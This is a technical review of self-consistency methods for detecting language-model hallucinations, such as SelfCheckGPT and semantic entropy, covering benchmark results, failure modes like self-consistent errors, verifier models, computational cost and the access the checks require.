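Manakul and colleagues ran the original experiment on GPT-3, then the strongest model available and now long obsolete. To avoid very obscure people, they drew 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. GPT-3 wrote a passage about each subject, and human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, judging 761 wholly false, 631 partly false and 516 accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of these and agreed fairly well on which were accurate (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they disagreed, the researchers used the harsher label.

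The table gives the main results with 20 samples per passage. The first three columns of figures are AUC-PR scores out of 100. The last is the correlation between a method's score for a passage and the human score, also multiplied by 100.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding wholly false sentences | Finding true sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
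| Token probabilities, average | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| Token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
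| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The prompting variant scores 93.42, the figure people usually quote. Because so many of the sentences are false, flagging at random already scores 72.96, which leaves only 27 points between chance and a perfect score of 100. The prompting variant gains 76% of those points, and the best token-probability score, at 87.51, gains 54%.

Chance scores are lower in the other columns. Prompting covered 55% of the distance from chance to a perfect score at finding true sentences, against 37% for the best token-probability score. The column for wholly false sentences leaves out 32 passages in which GPT-3 had invented everything, so it is probably the closest to what a user faces, which is a mostly sensible text with some inventions in it. Prompting covered only 33% of the distance in that column, and token probabilities covered 13%. Prompting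 came first in every column, but it can look excellent or mediocre on the same biographies depending on the column.

The chance level of the passage correlation doesn't depend on the share of false sentences. A correlation of 0.78 means the prompting scores account for about 61% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 33% for the best token-probability score. The passages that GPT-3 invented entirely may raise this correlation too, since a cluster of extreme cases tends to have that effect.

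Two of the five variants, the entailment classifier and prompting, did better than the best token-probability score at finding false sentences. They are the two that directly judge whether a sample supports a sentence. The other three did worse, so drawing samples was not enough by itself to beat token probabilities.

### Semantic entropy on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a wider range of models and questions. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). Each model answered 400 test questions per dataset, each in a single sentence. The models did not see the reference passages that some datasets supply, because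 they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. The researchers graded a low-temperature answer to each question and computed the entropy from ten samples at temperature 1.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. It was also stable, at 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. The alternatives were well behind:

- Ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different, scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning was worth about 0.1.
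- P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability it gives to the main answer being true, scored 0.698.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

Farquhar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, since the test counted every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that the method can't detect. That is fair for confabulations, but 0.790 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason. Farquhar and colleagues also noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive on very capable models.

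The test on GPT-4 was much smaller, with 150 claims from biographies of 21 people. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But P(True) had slightly higher accuracy once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

### Seventeen datasets and newer models

Newer and broader tests are less favourable to the check. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include question answering, summarisation, code, tool use and theorem-based problems. All the detectors scored the same responses, and those that needed samples used the same five, drawn at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers.

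The table gives the average AUROC over all the datasets for some of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of the answer were, according to the probabilities the model assigned them. Self-evaluation is the probability the model assigns to "False" when asked about its answer. SAPLMA is a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

| Detector | Access | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
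|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | black-box | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | black-box | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | black-box | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | grey-box | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | grey-box | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | grey-box | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
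| SAPLMA | white-box | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The self-consistency checks ranked in the middle. On the smallest Llama model, only three trained probes beat the BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT. On both Qwen models, perplexity and self-evaluation, which need no samples, beat both SelfCheckGPT variants. Besides their access to the model, the probes had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained them on labelled examples from the benchmark, which a self-consistency check doesn't need. The benchmark also left out SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant, which did best in the founding study.

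The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. On TriviaQA, the entailment variant scored 0.85, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.83 on the four models, in the order of the table, and beat perplexity on each. On TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and on code between 0.55 and 0.63. This pattern fits the theory behind the check, since a guessed fact tends to change between samples. But two correct programs can share almost no lines, and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences is unlikely to recognise them as equivalent.

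Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging their results gives about 0.64 for the entailment variant, 0.67 for BERTScore, 0.72 for perplexity and 0.74 for self-evaluation. On TriviaQA, the entailment variant fell to 0.72, below perplexity at 0.79. The strong trivia results may therefore not carry over to bigger models, though this evidence comes from only one.

#### Why did semantic entropy do so much worse?

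Semantic entropy scored about 0.6 in the study by Li and colleagues, against 0.79 in the earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues. Ordinary entropy scored higher than semantic entropy on all four models, reversing the earlier ranking. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, different models and many tasks that were not in the earlier study. But the results also disagree on SVAMP, a dataset that both studies used, where semantic entropy scored only 0.50 to 0.69 in the newer study.

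The form of the answers may partly explain this. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one-sentence answers, whereas Li and colleagues had the models reason through maths problems step by step. Two worked solutions can reach the same number without either entailing the other. If the software compares whole solutions, it will put them in different groups and report high entropy for a model that always gets the same answer. Someone using semantic entropy on long answers should extract the final answer first, or split the text into claims.

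Li and colleagues' scoring can also make weak detectors look better than they are. They looked at the test results before deciding whether a high score should count as a sign of hallucination, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.45 would be reported as 0.55. An AUROC only slightly above 0.5 in their tables is therefore weak evidence that a detector works at all.

### Small models, and a trap in pooled scores

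Cherif put 50 questions from each of three datasets to four small models. On the pooled 600 responses, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, 0.688, followed by self-consistency at 0.638. An entailment classifier that draws no samples scored 0.584. Semantic entropy, whose scores Cherif first had to reverse, reached 0.527.

The pooled figures are hard to interpret because the share of false responses varied widely between datasets. It was 93% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A detector that ranked responses only by their dataset, in that order, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, far above any of the real detectors, but it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one within a dataset.

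Within each dataset, the order is less clear:

| Dataset | Self-consistency | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The 0.93 is based on only five false responses, all from one model, so it deserves little weight. When Cherif averaged over combinations of model and dataset instead of pooling the responses, self-consistency came first, with 0.686 against 0.627. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, so the benchmark does not show which is better. Cherif also warns that the results may not hold for larger models.

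A response can still be false even when agreement between samples is high. In Cherif's data, 36% of responses were false in the eighth with the highest agreement, compared with 73% in the eighth with the lowest.

### A model already on people's devices

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. A self-consistency check suits this model because the developer interface does not expose token probabilities and often nobody checks the output before the user sees it. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A classifier using 15 features that a user might notice, such as length, hedging and readability, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only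 0.55.

Pandey and colleagues drew five samples per question and measured how much the final answers agreed. They compared this agreement with signals from a single answer, including the balance between hedging and verifying language in the model's reasoning.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K (grade-school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging language | 0.543 | 0.590 |
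| Hedging and confidence combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement between samples beat the best single-answer signal available to black-box users of this model by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on maths, so the extra samples clearly helped. The comparison excludes perplexity, which did well in Li and colleagues' tests, because these users can't compute it.

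The audit also measured the effect of having an app withhold answers when the samples disagree. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the app answered only 28.2% of the questions. The check blocked 54 of the model's 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of its 44 correct ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for a pub quiz.

On the audit's 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, the check cut confident made-up answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. Declining is always right on such questions, so a system that never answered anything would have a rate of 0%. The check also withheld 72% of the answers to ordinary factual questions, so some of this drop probably reflects a general tendency to withhold answers.

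None of these three 2026 studies tested a frontier model. The largest model Li and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and they list closed models behind an API as outside their scope. The most capable model for its time in any of the experiments here was GPT-4, and that experiment covered 150 claims. How well the check works on today's leading models is therefore unknown. It depends largely on how many of their remaining errors are self-consistent, meaning repeated in every sample.

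### Counting the calls

SelfCheckGPT generates N extra samples, then compares each sentence of the answer with each sample. Checking a ten-sentence answer therefore takes N + 10N = 11N calls on top of the original one.

| Samples (N) | Extra generations | Comparisons | Total extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 220 |

The expense of the comparisons depends on the method. Word counts need no model, and the entailment classifier is small enough to run locally. The prompting variant sends a request to a language model for every comparison, and checking the 238 GPT-3 biographies took 38,160 requests.

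The GPT-3 sentences average 23 tokens, so a ten-sentence answer is roughly 230 tokens long. At N = 20, the model writes 4,600 tokens of samples. For each prompted comparison, it reads a sample, a sentence and a short instruction, which total about 270 tokens, so it reads 54,000 tokens for all 200 comparisons. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and the same model writes the samples and makes the comparisons, the check costs about 68 times as much as the original answer at N = 20 and about 17 times as much at N = 5. Comparisons account for most of this cost, so a cheaper judge would save more than shorter samples. Manakul and colleagues call the prompting variant computationally heavy and suggest the entailment classifier as the practical choice. In their tests, the classifier scored less than one point below prompting at finding false sentences.

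When the judge is a small classifier, generating the samples takes most of the time. Li and colleagues timed their detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on one data-centre GPU. The entailment variant, with five samples per example, took 441 seconds per 100 examples, while the final scoring took only about 5 seconds per 100. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100. The two had almost the same AUROC on the four datasets timed, 0.770 and 0.773, so perplexity is worth trying first when token probabilities are available.

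For semantic entropy, comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes up to 20 entailment judgements for five answers and 90 for ten, so the number of judgements grows roughly with the square of N. It takes far fewer when the answers agree, because each new answer matches an existing group after a few comparisons. In a blog post on their paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the total at about ten times the computation of a plain answer. The version for long texts takes more computation because each claim needs three answers to each of six questions, so ten claims need 180 short generations before any comparisons.

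Users' waiting time doesn't have to grow in proportion to the extra work, because the samples are independent and a server can generate them at the same time. Pandey and colleagues point out that on a phone the extra work still takes time and drains the battery, and they suggest using the check only for high-stakes questions.

Cherif proposes a similar approach, in which a program estimates the risk of each question, sends 40% of them to an entailment classifier that needs no samples, and uses five model passes on the rest. This reduces the average to three passes. Cherif estimates the combination's AUROC at 0.634 by averaging the separate methods' scores, weighted by how often the program uses each. The combined system could do better or worse, depending on how well it identifies the risky questions.

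### How many samples are enough?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. In the founding study, the prompting variant's passage correlation was 76.47 with 4 samples and only 78.32 with 20. Replacing GPT-3 with ChatGPT as the judge made a bigger difference, raising the correlation with 4 samples from 73.11 to 76.47. Prompting with 4 samples also beat the entailment classifier with 20, which reached 74.14. Word counts needed the most samples before their performance levelled off, as expected, since that method estimates how common each word is.

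Other studies suggest a similar number of samples. Pandey and colleagues found that five samples captured most of the available signal on Apple's model. Farquhar and colleagues used ten in their main experiments, but wrote in their blog post that "5 or so" is plenty.

Extra samples help less and less, partly because sampling error shrinks slowly. If a claim appears in half of all possible samples, the share observed in N samples has a standard error of √(0.25/N), which is 0.22 for 5 samples, 0.11 for 20 and 0.06 for 80. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. More samples also improve only the estimate of how often the model repeats a claim. Once that estimate is good, most remaining errors come from mistakes in comparing claims with the samples and from false claims that the model repeats reliably, and more sampling doesn't fix either problem.

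The small gain between 4 and 20 samples may understate how much extra samples help in judging a single claim. A passage score averages over about eight sentences, which already smooths out much of the sampling noise. Suppose a true claim appears in 80% of samples and a false one in 30%, and the user accepts any claim found in more than half. With 5 samples, the user accepts the true claim 94% of the time and the false one 16% of the time. With 20 samples, the figures are 99.7% and 1.7%. For claims like these, a user could start with five samples and draw more only when those are split.

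## Which errors does the check miss, and which true claims does it flag?

A self-consistency check misses false claims that the model repeats in every sample. No scoring rule can fix this, because nothing in the samples distinguishes such a claim from a true one. A second model can catch many of these errors if it doesn't make the same ones. The check also flags true claims that vary between samples for reasons other than a gap in the model's knowledge.

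### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called these "self-consistent errors" and measured how well detectors find them. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment classifier to compare all 16 answers. The error counted as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

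Requiring all 15 samples to agree lowers the count of self-consistent errors, because it excludes an error that 14 samples repeat, though most checks would miss that error too. The low temperature raises the count. Suppose a model puts 90% on "Leeds" and 10% on "Bristol" at temperature 1, and this one token settles the answer. All 15 samples will then give "Leeds" 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Leeds" rises to 98.8%, and all 15 agree 83% of the time. For some of the errors in the self-consistent group, the answers would therefore vary at temperature 1, the setting SelfCheckGPT uses.

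Tan and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, one with only inconsistent errors and one with only self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

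| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. The second result is largely true by definition, since the researchers selected errors that show no variation and semantic entropy measures variation. The method's score can even fall below 0.5, because correct answers sometimes vary and so look more suspect than the errors. The other detectors, including the probes that read the model's activations, all did worse on self-consistent errors too. This is more informative because they don't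 compare samples. These errors seem to resemble knowledge inside the model as well as in its text.

The researchers also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Because AUROC averages over pairs of wrong and right answers, this shift can make the check worse at finding the remaining errors even as the models become more accurate. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC is then 0.81 for a small model that makes 80 inconsistent and 20 self-consistent errors, but 0.68 for a larger model that makes 20 of each.

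All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. There is a little evidence from a stronger model, GPT-4.1. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Ding that tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When more than 80% of the samples agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. This is weak evidence, because students on a course did the runs and didn't record the model version. Ding also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the options rather than their content.

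Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that fine-tuning introduces, but they didn't test either idea. If the first is right, a model could repeat a common myth as consistently as a fact, and results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fit that. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with five samples per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but both figures are close to zero.

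### Why a better score can't find them

Suppose all ten samples say that Penrith was born in Leeds. Every entry in the entailment matrix is then close to 1 whether the claim is true or false, so any score computed from the matrix alone is the same in both cases.

Xue and colleagues trained their graph neural network, a type suited to pairwise relations, on such matrices to estimate the ceiling for any score of this kind. The network could learn whatever pattern best separated right answers from wrong ones. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing score came close to the estimated ceiling for all three models tested (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B).

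The ceiling is only an estimate, since the network had two layers and a larger one might raise it slightly. Still, any large improvement probably has to come from information that isn't in the matrix. The best existing score differed from case to case, so a user needs graded answers to choose one.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. A simple readout attached to the model's activations gave the prediction. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on topics left out of training.

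The models' predicted accuracy tracked their real accuracy on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, but on less familiar material it tracked output consistency, or how far the model's probabilities were concentrated on one option. For one model trained on some medical topics and tested on others, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with real accuracy. This model was highly confident on many questions where it consistently chose the wrong option. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also tracked consistency.

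Outside its training domain, then, such a model's confidence gives a user much the same information as a self-consistency check and misses the same kind of errors, but it takes one query instead of many. Yax and colleagues studied only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better.

### Post-training and reasoning narrow the spread

A self-consistency check works only if the model's answers vary when it doesn't know something. Several recent studies indicate that post-training reduces this variation. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by shared pairs of words. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Any score based on the groups is then zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Token probabilities still weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on these questions,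 with an AUROC of 0.60.

The 40% depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. It came from word overlap, and when Liu compared the answers' vectors instead, the share rose to 79%. Word overlap tends to separate paraphrases, and comparing vectors tends to merge sentences that differ only in a name or date, so the true share may lie between the two. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. By word overlap, all ten answers fell into one group on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did on 38% at 1.5.

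Comparing models before and after post-training gives better evidence of the cause. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. In a family derived from Mistral-7B, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 4.0% after training on preferences. Tülu 3, a differently trained family, reached only 0.5%. Post-training therefore does reduce variety, but the size of the effect differs greatly between training recipes, so a user can't assume that one model behaves like another.

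Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training damaged calibration in this same Mistral family, so the two results are less independent than they look. They also found that size made little difference to calibration in their base models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models that were all post-trained, so post-training may explain part of the trend they attribute to scale.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that training removes more than wrong answers, so a narrower spread can't be assumed harmless. When models wrote a story beginning "Once upon a time", details such as the location varied less in stories from post-trained models than in those from base models. In most of the comparisons, larger post-trained models also varied less than smaller ones. A story has no correct location, so this loss of variety can't reflect better knowledge.

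Althoubi looked at the effect of reasoning, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from identical weights. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. If six of eight answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two "15", then C = (4×3 + 2×1)/(6×5) = 0.47.

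C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

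A high C doesn't mean that all the samples agree. If five of eight answers are right and the other three give the same wrong number, C is 1 but the samples disagree. The study suggests that reasoning leaves a detector with fewer errors to find, and that the remaining wrong answers are more alike.

### Rephrasing the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) rewords the question to expose errors that a model repeats across samples. GPT-3.5 answered no when asked whether 3691 is a prime number, wrongly giving 7 and 13 as factors, and further samples gave the same answer. But it correctly answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. SAC3 has a language model write ten rewordings of the question, collects an answer to each, and counts how many disagree with the original answer. It compares each question and answer together, since "no" to one wording can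 mean the same as "yes" to another.

Rewording the question raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on 500 questions about prime numbers, half with true answers and half with false ones. It raised the AUROC from 0.56 to nearly 1 on 500 questions about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college.

Every number in the first set is prime, so the right answer is always yes, and the right answer in the second set is always no. A model could therefore score perfectly by giving one fixed reply to every rewording in each set, without checking any number or senator. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the false answers themselves, so the test doesn't show how often the model would have made these errors.

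HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, is a fairer test. GPT-3.5 produced the false answers and people labelled them. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on a similar test with Google search questions. Most of the gain came from the first five rewordings.

Rewording the question catches errors that depend on its wording. It should rarely catch a misconception that the model repeats under any phrasing, although Zhang and colleagues did not test the two cases separately.

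### Asking a second model

SAC3 can also put the reworded questions to a second model, the verifier, which helps only if it can answer questions about the subject. With Guanaco-33B as the verifier, the AUROC was 0.88 on HotpotQA but 0.73 on the search questions, where rewording alone did better. On a version of the senator test that contained only false answers, rewording alone caught 97% of them and Guanaco alone caught 46%, largely because Guanaco declined to answer many of the questions.

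Xue and colleagues found more consistent gains. They compared ten answers from the original model with ten from a verifier and trained their graph network on both sets of comparisons. The estimated ceiling rose clearly, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model. With Llama-3-70B as verifier, the AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

Checking a 7-billion-parameter model against one with 70 billion adds about ten times the computation, so the two-stage method of Xue and colleagues consults the larger verifier only in borderline cases. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, getting 70% of the possible gain required consulting it on 40% to 49% of questions, and getting 95% required consulting it on 72% to 87%.

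A self-consistent error has a mean pairwise distance near zero, so the method accepts it at the first stage. This saves computation, but the second model never checks the errors for which it is most needed. A user who worries about these errors could instead flag answers whose samples disagree and send all the others to the second model. This would take more computation, especially if the first model's samples nearly always agree.

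Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe reads the second model's internal activations instead of sampling its answers. The probe gives this verifier the question and the original model's answer, and a small classifier trained on graded examples turns the resulting activations into an error score. The final score is a weighted average of this score and one from a similar probe on the original model. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the AUROC by an average of 0.06 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.08 when they came from different ones.

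The full method needs activations from both models, so it can't be used with models available only through an API. But the verifier's activations alone may work almost as well. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, a probe on the original model scored 0.825, a probe on the verifier, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. An open verifier could therefore, in principle, check text from a closed model if someone has graded enough of the closed model's answers to train the probe.

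#### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Every method that uses a second model depends on that model making different mistakes from the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure comes from one pair of models. Llama is five times larger than Qwen and probably answered many of those questions correctly, so the figure doesn't show how often two models agree when both are wrong.

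*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

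The two findings are compatible. If Llama had been wrong on 16% of Qwen's self-consistent errors and had repeated Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would have been 9.6%. A verifier is useful mainly because it can often answer correctly, and its agreement is weak evidence when it can't.

Shared training data could make the overlap larger. Most developers train on much of the same public web, so two models may have learned a misconception from the same pages. The verifier will then confirm the error, and the user will trust it more. TriviaQA and SciQ don't target popular myths, so the overlap could be well above 9.6% on questions that do. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The overlap may therefore grow as models improve.

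Different models can often give the same wrong answer on specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests shared training data as one possible cause. This is weaker evidence for factual questions, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they share no data.

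Users can reduce the risk somewhat through their choice of verifier. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger verifiers worked better, and a small verifier from a different model series did slightly better than one of the same size from the original model's series.

### True claims that the check flags

The check can flag a true claim that most samples leave out. Suppose Penrith did belong to an engineering society, and the model has learned this but mentions it in only 3 of 20 biographies because there is so much else to include. The prompting variant of SelfCheckGPT tends to count an omission as lack of support, so it would give the claim a score of about 0.85, which it might also give an invented claim. Broad prompts make this more likely because the samples can vary more in what they include. A narrow question about his membership avoids the problem because every sample then has to address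 that claim.

A model may also answer correctly at temperature 0 and incorrectly at higher temperatures, in which case the check flags the correct answer because the samples contradict it. Zhang and colleagues show ChatGPT answering this way on one of the senator questions.

Questions with several right answers also cause false alarms. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. A model that alternates between them looks uncertain even though both answers are correct. They found that errors rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Ambiguous questions make up about 16% of TriviaQA and, by one estimate, more than half of natural search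 queries.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Tomov and others in which consistency-based scores did little better than chance on ambiguous questions, and other work in which entropy and consistency still worked well on questions with several answers. The type of question may matter. In *MAQA* (2024), detectors lost much more accuracy on questions that call for several answers than on ambiguous ones. A model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way each time, so its samples would still agree.

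Giving the detector a label for whether each question was ambiguous improved its predictions, but ambiguity is hard to detect from the samples alone. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a mix of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, sample features such as the number of groups identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of about 0.54. The model's activations reached 0.73, but a black-box user can't see them and would do better to make the question more specific before sampling.

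The entailment judge causes further false alarms when it treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. Suppose it recognises matching answers 95% of the time, and ten samples all give the same correct answer in different words. To compute semantic entropy, the judge compares each of the other nine samples with the first. If its errors are independent, there is a 37% chance of at least one, which raises the entropy above zero even though all ten samples agree. A single error splits the samples 9–1 and gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. A threshold just above that removes most of these false alarms, but it also accepts answers where one sample in ten actually differs in meaning.

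## What access to the model does the check need, and is an API enough?

A self-consistency check requires new answers from the model that wrote the response, given the same input as before. An API is enough if the provider still offers that version of the model and the user has kept the input. Many people who want to check a text meet neither condition.

### The same model with the same input

At the time of checking, the user needs:

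1. the same version of the model
2. the same system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages
3. the same conversation up to the response under test
4. the same retrieved documents, if the system looked anything up
5. the same results from any tools the model used, such as a calculator or a currency converter
6. a temperature above zero

For each claim in the response, the check estimates a probability:

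a = P(a new answer supports the claim | model θ, input x)

The share of samples that support the claim approaches *a* as the number of samples grows. If the samples come from another model θ′, or from the same model with a different input x′, the share approaches a different number, and drawing more samples doesn't correct it. Only the temperature doesn't have to match. SelfCheckGPT uses different temperatures for the response and the samples, but a threshold chosen at one sampling temperature may not suit another.

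The check often flags correct claims when its samples are generated without the full original input. Suppose a shop's system prompt gives a return period of 45 days, and its chatbot correctly tells a customer so. Samples generated without the system prompt will contain answers such as 14 days, 30 days, or that it depends on the shop, so the check will flag the correct claim. Without the earlier conversation, the model can't answer a follow-up such as "And when did he move there?"

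Leaving documents out of the prompt can also hide an error. Suppose a staff handbook allows 28 days of leave, but the response gives 25, a more common figure. If the prompt includes the handbook, most samples give 28 and the check catches the mistake, but if the handbook is left out, most samples may give 25 and the check misses it.

The user should replay the stored documents and tool results instead of rerunning the search or tool. A second search may find different pages, and an exchange rate will have changed, so the samples would differ from the response for reasons unrelated to the model. But if a stored page contains an error, the samples will probably all repeat it.

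### What each method needs

An API is enough for the check. Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models that people can reach only through an API, and the recent audit of Apple's on-device model used only the public developer interface. Pandey and colleagues describe their check as "requiring no model access", by which they mean that it needs no token probabilities, activations or retraining. It still has to query the model.

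The table combines the classification by Li and colleagues with the methods described in earlier sections.

| Method | What it uses | Access | Needs the model again after the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the model's estimate in words | black-box | no, if the first prompt asked for it |
| SelfCheckGPT, all five variants | text of the samples | black-box | yes |
| Discrete semantic entropy | text of the samples | black-box | yes |
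| Mean pairwise distance, eigenvalue and kernel scores | text of the samples | black-box | yes |
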